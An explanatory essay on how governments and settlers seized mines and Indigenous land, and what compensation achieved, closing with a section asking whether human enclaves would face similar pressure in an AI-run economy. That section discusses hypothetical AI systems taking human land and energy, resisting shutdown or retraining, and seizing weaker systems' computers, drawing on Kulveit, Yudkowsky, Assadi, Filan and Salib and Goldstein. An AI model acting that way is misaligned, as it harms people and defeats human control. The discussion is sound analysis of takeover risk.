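Similar disputes arose over gold and uranium in 2025. In January, the Canadian company Barrick stopped work at the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines in Mali after officials blocked its exports and seized some of its gold. In June, with gold above $3,000 an ounce, a Malian court put the mines under a temporary administrator. The two sides settled in November, and Barrick regained control. Niger's government also announced in June that it was nationalising the Somaïr uranium mine, which the French company Orano had run. Uranium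 was much more expensive than it had been five years earlier, but well below its peak of early 2024. Both countries had military governments that had fallen out with France, so high prices were probably not the only reason.

### How a tribe differs from an oil company

A government that seizes one company's mine may find it hard to attract another company, since companies can usually invest in a different country. Some people similarly expect AI systems to respect human property because each would fear the precedent. Indigenous peoples could warn one another about broken treaties, but few could refuse to deal with the United States. A company can also ask its home government for help, while a tribe could usually appeal only to the government that had broken the treaty.

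The findings about institutions are also hard to apply here. The nineteenth-century United States would have scored near the top of the seven-point scale because it had an elected Congress and independent courts. But most Native Americans could not vote, and the Supreme Court declined in *Lone Wolf* to protect them from Congress. Limits on a country's leaders mainly help people whom the legislature and courts are willing to defend. Carlos, Feir and Redish argue that economists have misunderstood central themes of American history by neglecting the dispossession of Indigenous nations.

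The biggest difference is that a government can usually keep its promise to an oil company by not seizing anything, whereas keeping a treaty often meant sending soldiers against its own citizens. A gold find brought more trespassers and more voters who sympathised with them. Grant broke the promise to protect the Black Hills when he told the Army to stop resisting the miners, before Congress took any land.

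The raid-or-trade model treats outsiders as one group that compares its costs with its gains. In practice, miners kept the gold, while soldiers did most of the fighting and taxpayers funded most of it. Georgia wanted the Cherokee land, and taxpayers across the country paid for much of the removal. So a seizure could benefit the people who pressed for it even if it made the country poorer.

The Osage minerals fit the model poorly, because Congress let the tribe keep them even after they became enormously valuable. It may have done so partly because oil companies could drill under a lease, so taking title would have saved them little more than the payments they owed the tribe.

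### Remedies and their record

A government has less to gain from a seizure if its share of oil income rises with the price. Engel and Fischer recommend contracts that give the government most of any exceptional profit. But most of the contracts that Stroebel and van Benthem studied give the government about the same share of each extra dollar at any price. In Norway, the government received about 63 cents per barrel for every $1 rise in the price, whether oil cost $60 or $100. Angola was the only clear exception, with a share that rose from 65 cents to 76.

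Stroebel and van Benthem suggest several reasons. A company that asks for protection against seizure may seem not to trust the government, and high tax rates encourage companies to move profits abroad on paper. A government could also break a price-linked agreement as easily as a simpler one.

On reserved land, a royalty that rises with the price has a different effect, because the money goes to the people who hold the guarantee. With such a royalty, the Navajo would not have been stuck at 37.5 cents a ton as coal prices rose. But it would not make the land safer from seizure, because outsiders would avoid a larger royalty by taking it. For that, the holders would have to give outsiders a larger share. In the worked example, outsiders gain 88 by taking the land, so the holders could keep no more than 12 of its 100 without making seizure the better option. Sharing the income protects the holders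 much better if taking the land is already expensive.

Companies can also spread out what they give the government, so that it has more to lose by breaking the agreement while much of the benefit is still to come. FREE Policy Briefs summarises research showing that oil investment, production and tax payments come about two years later where governments face few restraints. An indigenous people that had already ceded most of its land could not use this method.

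A government has more to lose from a seizure when outsiders can enforce the agreement. Stroebel and van Benthem recommend investment treaties, which let a company bring a claim before international arbitrators and then pursue the government's assets abroad. Sauvant and Wells (2021) write in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* that these treaties now prevent governments from easily renegotiating contracts that turn out to be too generous. That protects investors, but it can also hold a poor country to a bad deal it signed before anyone knew how rich the deposit was.

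Arbitrators cannot use force to carry out their rulings. Venezuela forced ConocoPhillips out of its oil projects in 2007. In 2019 arbitrators awarded the company about $8.7 billion, which it spent years trying to collect. In September 2025 another panel told Niger not to sell the uranium stored at Somaïr. That November, Orano said a convoy had left with some of it.

Indigenous peoples have fewer outside bodies to turn to. In one of the best-known cases, the Awas Tingni community in Nicaragua complained after the government let a company log its forest. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Nicaragua to mark out the community's land and grant title to it, which the community received in 2008. The ruling gave the community a claim that the government could not simply abolish by statute, even though the court had no soldiers or money to offer.

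A government that owns a minority share of a project can still gain the rest by seizing it, even though shared ownership is meant to give it an interest in the project's success. Mali already owned 20% of Loulo-Gounkoto, and Niger owned more than a third of Somaïr. Shared ownership protects a company better when the government would struggle to run the project alone. Barrick was able to stop work at Loulo-Gounkoto, which cost Mali income from its largest gold mine, and this probably helped the company more than Mali's 20% share did.

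## Does compensation preserve the community that is paid?

Money can usually compensate a company for losing an oilfield, because the company invested to earn money. A people may want its land for burial grounds, hunting or ceremonies tied to that particular place, which no payment can replace. American and Australian courts still offer mostly money to peoples who have lost land.

### A right to refuse and a right to payment

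In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) described three ways the law can protect what someone owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts, so the owner can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a value set by a court or another part of the state, even if the owner would have demanded more. An inalienability rule forbids a sale even if both sides want one.

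The same asset can come under all of these rules. A private buyer has to persuade a homeowner to sell, but the government can take the house for public use and pay for it, and the law may bar the owner from selling while drunk.

The three-fourths rule in the Sioux treaty was formally a property rule, meaning that the land could not be taken without Sioux consent. But Congress's plenary power left the Sioux with only a liability rule, under which the government could take the land and owe compensation. A guarantee backed only by compensation therefore allows a forced sale at a price set by someone else. The order to remove the Osage wind farm was closer to a property rule.

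Forced sales make sense in some settings, such as when a railway needs land from hundreds of owners, any one of whom could hold out for most of the profit. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that where bargaining is expensive, a forced transfer with damages can produce the same result as a successful bargain. But it does so only if the damages equal what the owner lost.

Suppose some land would fetch 10 on the market, its holders would not sell for less than 40, and a mining company values it at 15. Under a property rule, the company does not buy the land. If the company can take the land at the market price, it gains 5 and the holders lose 30, so the two sides together are 25 worse off.

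Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* summarises lawyers' rule of thumb for choosing between a veto and damages. A veto works better when value is hard to judge and bargaining is easy, and damages work better when the reverse is true. By that test, land that a people holds in common should usually come with a veto, because a sacred mountain is hard to price and a company has to negotiate with one tribe instead of hundreds of owners.

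### The price of the Black Hills

At the 5% rate given in the opinion published by Justia, simple interest on the Black Hills' 1877 value of $17.1 million is $855,000 a year. Over the 103 years to 1980, that adds up to about $88 million, or about $105 million including the original value. Published figures for the award range from $100 million to $105 million, which may be partly because interest was counted to different years.

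Scherer calls the interest compound but gives the simple-interest figure, $88 million. Compound interest would have made the total about $2.6 billion, 25 times the simple-interest total. Simple interest understates what the Sioux lost by waiting, because they could have reinvested each year's interest if they had been paid in 1877.

Setting the price as of 1877 also left all later gains with the miners. The Homestake mine in the Black Hills produced some 40 million ounces of gold before it closed in 2002, worth more than $800 million even at the 1877 gold price. Much of that went to mining costs. No buyer in 1877 could have known how much gold there was, but a people with a veto could have asked for a royalty instead of a fixed sum.

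### Why the Sioux refused the money

PBS (2011) reported that the tribes say the Black Hills were never for sale and that accepting the money would amount to selling them. Ross Swimmer, a former federal trustee for American Indians, said, "They didn't want the money. They wanted the Black Hills." Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala Sioux, stopped the payment in 1980, according to Nauman (2025). The Interior Department has invested the money since then.

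Nobody outside the government and the tribes knows exactly how much the fund holds. PBS put it well above $1 billion in 2011, and Scherer gives more than $2 billion. When a CNN reporter asked the department for the balance in 2025, the Oglala objected. According to Nauman, they argued that companies would bargain harder with tribes they thought were rich and that individuals would press for a payout. These fears are reasonable, but secrecy also makes it harder for members to judge how much they give up by refusing the money.

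Some members would rather have the money. A group of them sued for a share when the fund held about $900 million, arguing that the government would never return the Hills. If 100,000 people divided $2 billion equally, each would get $20,000, a large sum for families on some of the poorest reservations in the country. But it would be a single payment, and later generations would get neither the land nor the fund.

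### Courts paid money, and Congress returned land

The Indian Claims Commission, which first ruled for the Sioux, awarded tribes about $818 million between 1946 and 1978. It interpreted its statute as allowing only money. It generally valued land at the date of the loss, without interest, and could subtract some of what the government had spent on the tribe. Payment ended the tribe's claim, and with it the main legal route to getting the land back.

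The Western Shoshone refused compensation for their land, but this did not preserve their claim to it. The commission had awarded them about $26 million for some 24 million acres, mostly in Nevada. Two Shoshone sisters, Mary and Carrie Dann, kept grazing cattle on part of the land without a federal permit, saying that their people still owned it. In *United States v. Dann* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the government had paid the tribe by putting the money into a Treasury account on its behalf. In 2004 Congress ordered most of the fund paid out to individual Shoshone.

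The Sioux refusal to accept compensation probably has more political than legal force. When the Oglala sued to recover the Black Hills in 1980, federal courts dismissed the case because Congress had made the Indian Claims Commission the only forum for such claims.

Congress can return land, as it did for Taos Pueblo in New Mexico. In 1906 the government put Blue Lake, the Pueblo's most sacred site, into a national forest, and the Pueblo spent decades asking for it back. The Indian Claims Commission ruled in 1965 that the government had taken the land without paying, but the Pueblo wanted the lake instead of compensation. In December 1970 President Richard Nixon signed a law that placed 48,000 acres around the lake in trust for the Pueblo, mainly for religious and other traditional uses.

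People from the Pueblo kept up their ceremonies at the lake throughout the 64 years of federal control, so the fact that it remains central to their religion does not prove that the return saved the community. After the return, however, they no longer needed the Forest Service's permission. The return was also unusually easy for Congress to grant because the land was already federal and had no towns on it, though opponents worried that other tribes would ask for the same.

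The Black Hills are much larger and include towns, mines and Mount Rushmore. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land there, excluding private property and the monument, but his bill never reached a vote. Perez (2026) reports in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* that all nine tribal nations in the state voted in June 2026 to develop a new bill covering federal land. According to *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned* (Rooney, 2026), supporters have been working on it since 2020 and hope it would protect the area from mining.

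The Sioux have been buying back small pieces of land. In 2012, several tribes together bought about 1,900 acres at Pe' Sla, a sacred prairie in the Black Hills. In 2024, a Cheyenne River youth organisation bought land beside Bear Butte, another sacred site (Fortune, 2024). In both cases, the buyers paid for land that the government had taken from their ancestors.

### What happened at Fort Berthold

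The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara of Fort Berthold, in North Dakota, accepted money for the land that the Garrison Dam would flood, though they had little choice. The dam was part of the same federal programme as the Oahe Dam, which flooded part of Standing Rock. Congress at first required the Army to offer the tribes replacement land of comparable quality. The Interior Secretary rejected the Army's offer as unsuitable, and the government offered cash instead while construction continued. The tribal chairman, George Gillette, wept as he watched the contract being signed in May 1948.

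The government took about 152,000 acres, roughly a quarter of the reservation, including nearly all of its good farmland. It paid about $12.6 million, part of which had to cover the cost of moving. Some 325 families, about four-fifths of the people there, had to leave the valley for dry, windy uplands.

The reservoir flooded Elbowoods, the town with the reservation's hospital and government offices, and a full replacement for the hospital did not open until 2011. The water also split the remaining land into separate pieces, leaving relatives and neighbours who had lived close together a long drive apart. Families who had fed themselves from gardens, cattle and wild plants in the valley became more dependent on wages and welfare. Members also argued over whether to invest the compensation together or divide it among individuals.

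A federal advisory committee concluded in 1986 that the tribes deserved more compensation. In 1992 Congress created a $149.2 million fund for them, in the same law that compensated Standing Rock, and allowed them to spend only the interest.

The dam's harm is hard to measure. Many people at Fort Berthold blame it for the spread of diabetes, but diabetes also became common on reservations that lost no land to dams. The reservoir did directly cause the loss of the hospital and the division of the reservation, and the first payment did not repair either.

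The land and minerals that the tribes kept or recovered have been worth more to them than the compensation. The reservation lies over the Bakken oilfield, and since the late 2000s oil has brought the tribes much more than both payments combined. The original settlement also took the minerals under the reservoir, but Congress returned them in 1984.

### How Australian courts price cultural loss

Australian judges have tried to put a price on cultural loss, which the American awards mostly left out. Under the Native Title Act, they assess it separately from economic loss. Cultural loss covers the damage to a people's spiritual connection with its country.

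The first major case concerned government land grants and public works in the small Northern Territory town of Timber Creek. In *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased)* (2019), the High Court of Australia set economic loss at half the land's ordinary market value because the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples had not held exclusive rights to it. The court also upheld A$1.3 million for cultural loss. The NLC (2019), the land council for the area, put the total at A$2.53 million, including simple interest.

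A much larger claim followed over the Solomon iron mines in Western Australia. The state granted leases to the mining company Fortescue while the Yindjibarndi people's native title claim was still before the courts, and mining began in 2012. The courts recognised their title in 2017. The Federal Court of Australia sets out the facts in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026). Fortescue has closed off more than 135 square kilometres, which the Yindjibarndi cannot enter without its permission. Fortescue's documents list 240 heritage places from which it removed artefacts, and the mine has completely destroyed 124 of those places. The government approved all of this without the Yindjibarndi corporation's approval.

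The Yindjibarndi asked for more than A$800 million for economic loss. They argued that mining companies in the region typically pay traditional owners a royalty of about 0.5%, and that a fair price was what Fortescue would have had to offer for their consent. Justice Stephen Burley rejected this method and also found that their evidence had not proved the royalty figure. He based economic loss on the value of the land, most of which suits only grazing. This came to A$136,757, plus A$217,152 in compound interest, according to Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal $150 Million Federal Court Native Title*.

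The Yindjibarndi asked for A$1 billion for cultural loss, while the state and Fortescue proposed A$10 million or less. Burley awarded A$150 million. He compared the case with Timber Creek and a ruling earlier in 2026 on the McArthur River mine in the Northern Territory, but warned against relying on a rate per hectare.

| Case | Area (sq km) | Award for cultural loss | Award per sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
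| Timber Creek, 2019 | 1.27 | A$1.3 million | A$1.02 million |
| McArthur River, 2026 | 130.7 | A$60 million, before a A$6 million deduction for an earlier agreement | A$0.46 million |
| Yindjibarndi, 2026 | 563 | A$150 million | A$0.27 million |

At the Timber Creek rate, the Yindjibarndi would have received about A$576 million, which Burley considered excessive. Most of the 563 square kilometres lies outside the mine and has suffered much less damage. He gave weight to the destroyed sites, the exclusive rights the Yindjibarndi held over most of the mine area, and their inability to teach children about places they can no longer visit. But they still have other country, and their rights over the mine area will revive when the leases end, though they may not get full access until 2100. The judgment explains these factors at length but gives no formula for turning them into A$150 million.

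It also leaves out the harm from a split within the community. The Yindjibarndi had divided over whether to make an agreement with Fortescue, and a rival group broke away. The Yindjibarndi's corporation blamed the company and asked for compensation. Burley held that the negotiations were not part of the lease grants for which the law allows compensation, and that the evidence did not show Fortescue's conduct had caused the split.

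The amount may still change. The Yindjibarndi voted unanimously in July to appeal. Western Australia is also appealing and says it wants the law clarified for future settlements (Xinhua, *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue*, 2026). Fortescue has since filed its own appeal (McNamara, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling*, 2026).

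### When compensation helps

A payment can deter a taking if the people deciding on it expect to pay and the price is high enough to matter to them. When Congress took the Black Hills in 1877, it had no reason to expect the award made a century later. At Fort Berthold, the Army began building the dam before the parties had agreed on a price.

The Yindjibarndi ruling should do more to encourage companies to reach agreements before they mine. If it survives the appeals, a company that mines without an agreement can expect to pay many times the A$10 million or less that Fortescue and the state thought was fair. But the award is less than a fifth of the royalties that the Yindjibarndi claimed, so refusing to pay royalties could still be cheaper. The ruling may also do little to restrain the state, because Western Australian law makes the mining company pay compensation for leases that the state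 granted.

Compensation can also fund lasting institutions, as it did for Alaska's regional corporations. The evidence is strongest where the people kept or regained land and held much of the money in common. In 1980 the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot of Maine settled a claim to much of the state for $81.5 million. They spent two-thirds of the money on land and put the rest in trust. They could buy land because large tracts of private forest were for sale in Maine, whereas much of the Black Hills belongs to the federal government, which has not offered to sell it.

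## Would human enclaves in an AI-run economy face the same pressure?

The Maine tribes could use their settlement money to regain land because timber owners were willing to sell. In an economy run mostly by AI systems, people might find no affordable land for sale. Some might then depend on human enclaves, meaning territory or assets that the law sets aside for humans. Nobody has created such an enclave, so any forecast has to rely on theory, history and a few early disputes over data centres.

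### What an enclave would hold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the economy without a sudden revolt by AI systems. People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, most of this income will stop. In the milder outcome, people stay rich through shares or state payments but direct less and less of the economy. In the worse one ("absolute disempowerment"), they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy.

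Human enclaves could face the same pressure if AI systems outcompeted humans for land, energy and raw materials. The prices of these resources would rise even as other goods became cheaper. If AI systems could also use the resources more efficiently than humans, there would be economic pressure to divert the resources from human uses, even without any hostility towards humans.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are flourishing but have little influence on the countries around them. Extending the comparison to land and treaties is an inference, as are the parallels in this table.

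| What an enclave might hold | How people could lose the benefit | Similar past loss |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Forced sale, seizure or pollution | Kiowa and Comanche reservation; Church Rock |
| Water and energy | Outsiders use up a shared supply | The aquifer under Black Mesa |
| Minerals | A long lease at a low fixed price | Navajo coal |
| Sunlight | Structures in space block it | None |
| Shares and other financial claims | Managers divert the income, or prices outrun it | Osage headrights |

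An enclave that lived on a fixed income would suffer most if food, land and power became expensive. Owning farms and power plants would protect it from those prices, but every price rise would give outsiders more reason to take the farms and plants.

### Data centres on and around reserved land

AI has already increased the demand for resources on or near indigenous land. It has contributed to the demand for copper and nuclear power behind the disputes at Oak Flat and White Mesa, and developers now want sites for data centres. Honor the Earth, an Indigenous group that campaigns against data centres, counts at least 106 proposals on or near Native land, according to Mother Jones' *In Indian Country, Data Centers Come With a Familiar Threat of Colonialism* (2026). Many may never be built, and "near" can include sites some distance away.

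Fitzgerald explains in *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for data centers* that tribes often have large tracts of undeveloped land. Campaigners told *Mother Jones* that companies also hope to avoid state regulation and expect poorer tribes not to sue. If the campaigners are right, the separate legal status that protects a reservation can also attract developers. A human enclave with its own laws might have the same problem.

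Several tribes have refused data centres. In November 2025 the Muscogee (Creek) Nation's National Council rejected a developer's plan to build on a 5,570-acre ranch where the tribe raises cattle and its citizens hunt and gather food. In March 2026 the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma considered signing a confidentiality agreement with a data centre startup. All 24 council members present voted instead for an indefinite moratorium, which covers even discussions with developers, according to KGOU's *As data centers eye Oklahoma, tribes weigh the costs* (2026). The Northern Cheyenne, who fought coal leases in the 1970s, have also voted for a ban, according to Ironcloud's *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause “irreparable harm,” Native activist says* (2026). Other tribes have welcomed data centres, according to Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026).

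Banning data centres on a reservation does not stop projects next door. The Pyramid Lake Paiute of Nevada passed a ban on 21 August 2026, but their lake depends on the Truckee River, and developers are building upstream. Early in the twentieth century, a dam diverted the river's water to farms, and the neighbouring Winnemucca Lake dried up. The tribe's chairman, Steven Wadsworth, said in KUNR's *Northern Nevada tribes speak out against data centers* (2026) that the area has neither the water nor the power lines for more data centres. His community already loses power briefly on many summer afternoons. These fears are about future projects, and nobody has shown that data centres have lowered Pyramid Lake.

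Page, Arizona, agreed in October 2025 to sell 500 acres of former Navajo land for $7 million to a company that hopes to build a one-gigawatt data centre. The nearest Navajo community, the LeChee Chapter, unanimously opposed the sale, but the land is now outside the reservation. The city has not committed any water to the project, according to KUNC's *Hualapai Tribe enacts moratorium to halt 'irresponsible development of hyperscale data centers'* (2026). In Oklahoma, Sand Springs approved an 827-acre Google project within the Osage reservation's historical boundaries. The Osage kept the minerals there but lost most of the surface, so they have much less say over what companies build.

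Land can also lose protection because a government prefers another use for it. In July 2026, President Donald Trump ordered changes to the boundaries of two national monuments in Utah, Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante. Fitzgerald reports that the stated aim was to put land to "a higher-priority use", such as mining. Native nations objected. The monuments are not reserved land, but the argument for shrinking them resembles the pressure Kulveit and colleagues expect.

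No government in these cases broke a guarantee to make room for a data centre. A data-centre developer that a tribe turns away can usually build elsewhere, whereas a copper company has to mine where the ore is. Tribes may find it harder to keep refusing if the best alternative sites fill up.

### Would AI systems spare a little sunlight?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects some people's expectation that AI systems will leave Earth alone because the solar system has far more energy and material than Earth does. He imagines superintelligent systems surrounding the Sun with a shell that captures all its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce their energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

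The geometry supports his figure. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth intercepts a disc of its own radius *r*, so its share is:

*πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰*

Yudkowsky compares this with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. He could spend the $77 on countless other things, so he is unlikely to choose any particular one unless he wants it.

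An AI system would give up so little by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth that it might do so if it cared slightly about humans or saw a slight risk in harming them. This is an inference, but Yudkowsky accepts part of it. He says that about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts a person, would keep every human body running if an AI system wanted that. This is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing food and heating homes would take much more. He disagrees with people who think the size of the solar system would protect humans from AI systems that did not care about them at all.

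In the raid-or-trade model, land with little value is safe only if taking it costs more than the land is worth. An enclave worth almost nothing to AI systems could still be in danger if they could take it for free.

The sunlight figure also applies to a distant stage. Until AI systems can build on a large scale in space, they will need land and power on Earth, and an enclave would hold a much larger share of those. Trust land makes up about 2.5% of the United States, which is some 50 million times Earth's share of the Sun's light. Past pressure on reservations is therefore a better guide to the early years of an AI economy than to a future in which AI systems can use all of the Sun's light.

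### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that the law should let advanced AI systems earn wages and own property. The AIs would then depend on the same legal system that protects human property, so they would be reluctant to damage it. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that every other owner would fear being next, so people would work and invest less. He cites Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops, though a civil war caused part of the drop. He thinks the same fear would protect humans even if they no longer did any useful work.

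Daniel Filan challenged this argument in 2026, when he interviewed Assadi for episode 48 of AXRP, his podcast about AI risk. He said that property rights are useful because they encourage productive people to work and invest, so AI systems might protect everyone who produces something and take from humans, who would produce nothing. Assadi answered that newer AI systems would eventually make today's obsolete. Because today's systems would then have savings but no work, he said, they would not want to set a precedent for taking property from those who produce nothing.

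This answer works only if AI systems expect to become obsolete. Filan suggested that the most advanced ones might not, and that they could use the computers of weaker systems to run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker systems might go on strike or destroy their own computers before anyone could take them.

Filan also worried that one breach would lead to others. If each of 100 AI systems independently had a 0.5% chance of taking human property, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi shared the concern but thought AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the United States could hardly have policed its own president, Andrew Jackson.

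The two also discussed whether taking only part of people's property might be rational. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which Assadi says might have left them needing only about a tenth of their land. The government would have acquired the rest through what Assadi called a "semi-coerced sale". He considers the plan economically rational but does not claim it was just. A human enclave could lose most of its territory in the same way, even if property rights in general held.

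Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain a single AI system that could do without everyone else. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if governments adopted his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

His argument also depends on someone being willing to enforce property rights. A land title has little value if nobody with power will defend it. The Cherokees won in the Supreme Court and still lost their land because Jackson would not enforce the ruling. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to protect a human enclave.

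### Did taking Native American land backfire?

Assadi argues that Cherokee removal was irrational for the United States because it led other tribes to distrust American promises, which made later negotiations harder and the Indian wars more costly. He gives no figures, and the evidence for his claim is mixed.

Removal was expensive for American taxpayers. The attempt to remove the Seminoles from Florida led to a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842. About 1,500 American soldiers died, and the usual estimates of the war's cost start at $30 million, six times what the government promised the Cherokees for their land. But the war is not evidence that the United States turned other peoples against it by breaking its guarantees to the Cherokees. The Seminoles were resisting their own removal, and the fighting began in the same month that a few Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota.

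The shift from treaties to battles after 1840 fits Assadi's theory, but the gold rushes and the growth of the Army could also explain it. Other peoples kept signing treaties, including 18 in California and those with the Sioux and Shoshone in 1868. They may have trusted the government less, but they had few other ways to protect any of their land.

Taking indigenous land also does not seem to have made settlers' own property less secure. Many homesteaders built houses on land taken from tribes on doubtful terms, and they probably would not have put in so much work if they had expected their own land to be taken too.

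Settlers had little fear that taking tribal land would set a precedent for taking their own farms, because American law protected those farms much better. If AI systems distinguished just as clearly between their own property and that of humans, they could take from humans without much fear of setting such a precedent.

Assadi doubts that humans and AI systems would divide the world this way, because he expects them to work in many of the same organisations. He also thinks a shared legal system protects weaker owners, just as a man selling ice cream on a beach does not fear that Amazon will seize his stock. But Oklahoma's allotment owners shared a legal system with their white neighbours, and county courts still gave guardians control of the owners' money. A shared legal system offers little protection if the courts can declare some owners unfit to manage their property.

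His examples of restrained conquest have a similar weakness. He notes that the Mongols, the Spanish in Mexico and the British in India all left some property with the people they conquered. In the interview, he said that the Mongols taxed Chinese farmers instead of killing them, and that the Spanish kept Aztec royalty as nobles because it made Mexico easier to govern. Both groups were still useful to their rulers, but humans in a fully automated economy might not be.

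One AI system or its owner could also profit from taking an enclave, as Georgia did from removal, while other AI systems and owners suffered from the loss of trust.

### What humans could offer in trade

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade would give humans and AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can shut it down or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's, which gives the system a reason to resist. The result may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first even though both would be better off at peace.

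To solve this problem, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI system could then develop a cancer cure in return for computing power, for example. Each exchange would leave both sides slightly better off, and a side that attacked the other would lose all the gains from future exchanges. A peace treaty would not solve the problem, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue to enforce it.

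This requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is better at everything can still gain by focusing on what it does best and buying the rest. In Yudkowsky's example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another, but trade still cuts the faster country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the slower country's from 50 to 45.

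He accepts this principle but points out that it compares trade only with no trade, not with taking the other side's land. Europeans could gain from trading with Native Americans and still gain more by taking their land. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying a person's work earns an AI system a profit of 3, while the land and energy that support that person could earn it 20. Taking them is then more profitable than trading unless it costs more than 17. The gains from trade may also be small if an AI system can cheaply run another copy of itself to do the work.

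Humans might be able to bargain with their power to delay projects as well as their labour. Alaska Natives obtained land and money because they could delay an oil pipeline. As long as AI systems need people to run power plants, make chips or approve new projects, humans could demand lasting protections in return. That bargaining power would shrink as machines took over those jobs, so humans would probably get better terms by settling early.

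### Where the comparison is weak

Native Americans tended to keep land that farmers did not want, but choosing poor land might not protect a human enclave. AI systems would not need fertile soil or a mild climate, and they might use deserts for solar power or cold places for cooling computers. New technology could also make ordinary rock worth mining. Uranium, for example, had few uses before the nuclear age. If AI speeds up research, such discoveries could come much more often, so that no land would stay worthless for long. This is speculation, and new technology could also make some resources less valuable by providing substitutes.

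Humans also start from a much stronger position than indigenous peoples did. They own nearly all the world's property, control its governments and decide how to train AI systems. They could write protections for enclaves before anyone wanted the land, and could give residents a veto instead of only a right to compensation. But the people who write these rules may not need the enclaves themselves. Human companies and officials are behind all the data centre projects near reserved land, so the first threat to an enclave might come from other humans who profit from AI.

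The hardest difference to judge is in goals. Settlers wanted farms and miners wanted gold, but future AI systems could want almost anything, and nobody knows what. If they cared about human welfare, they might protect people even without a legal guarantee. If one system aimed to take everything and could do so without help, no guarantee would stop it. Legal protection would matter most if AI systems pursued their own interests but still depended on one another and on people.
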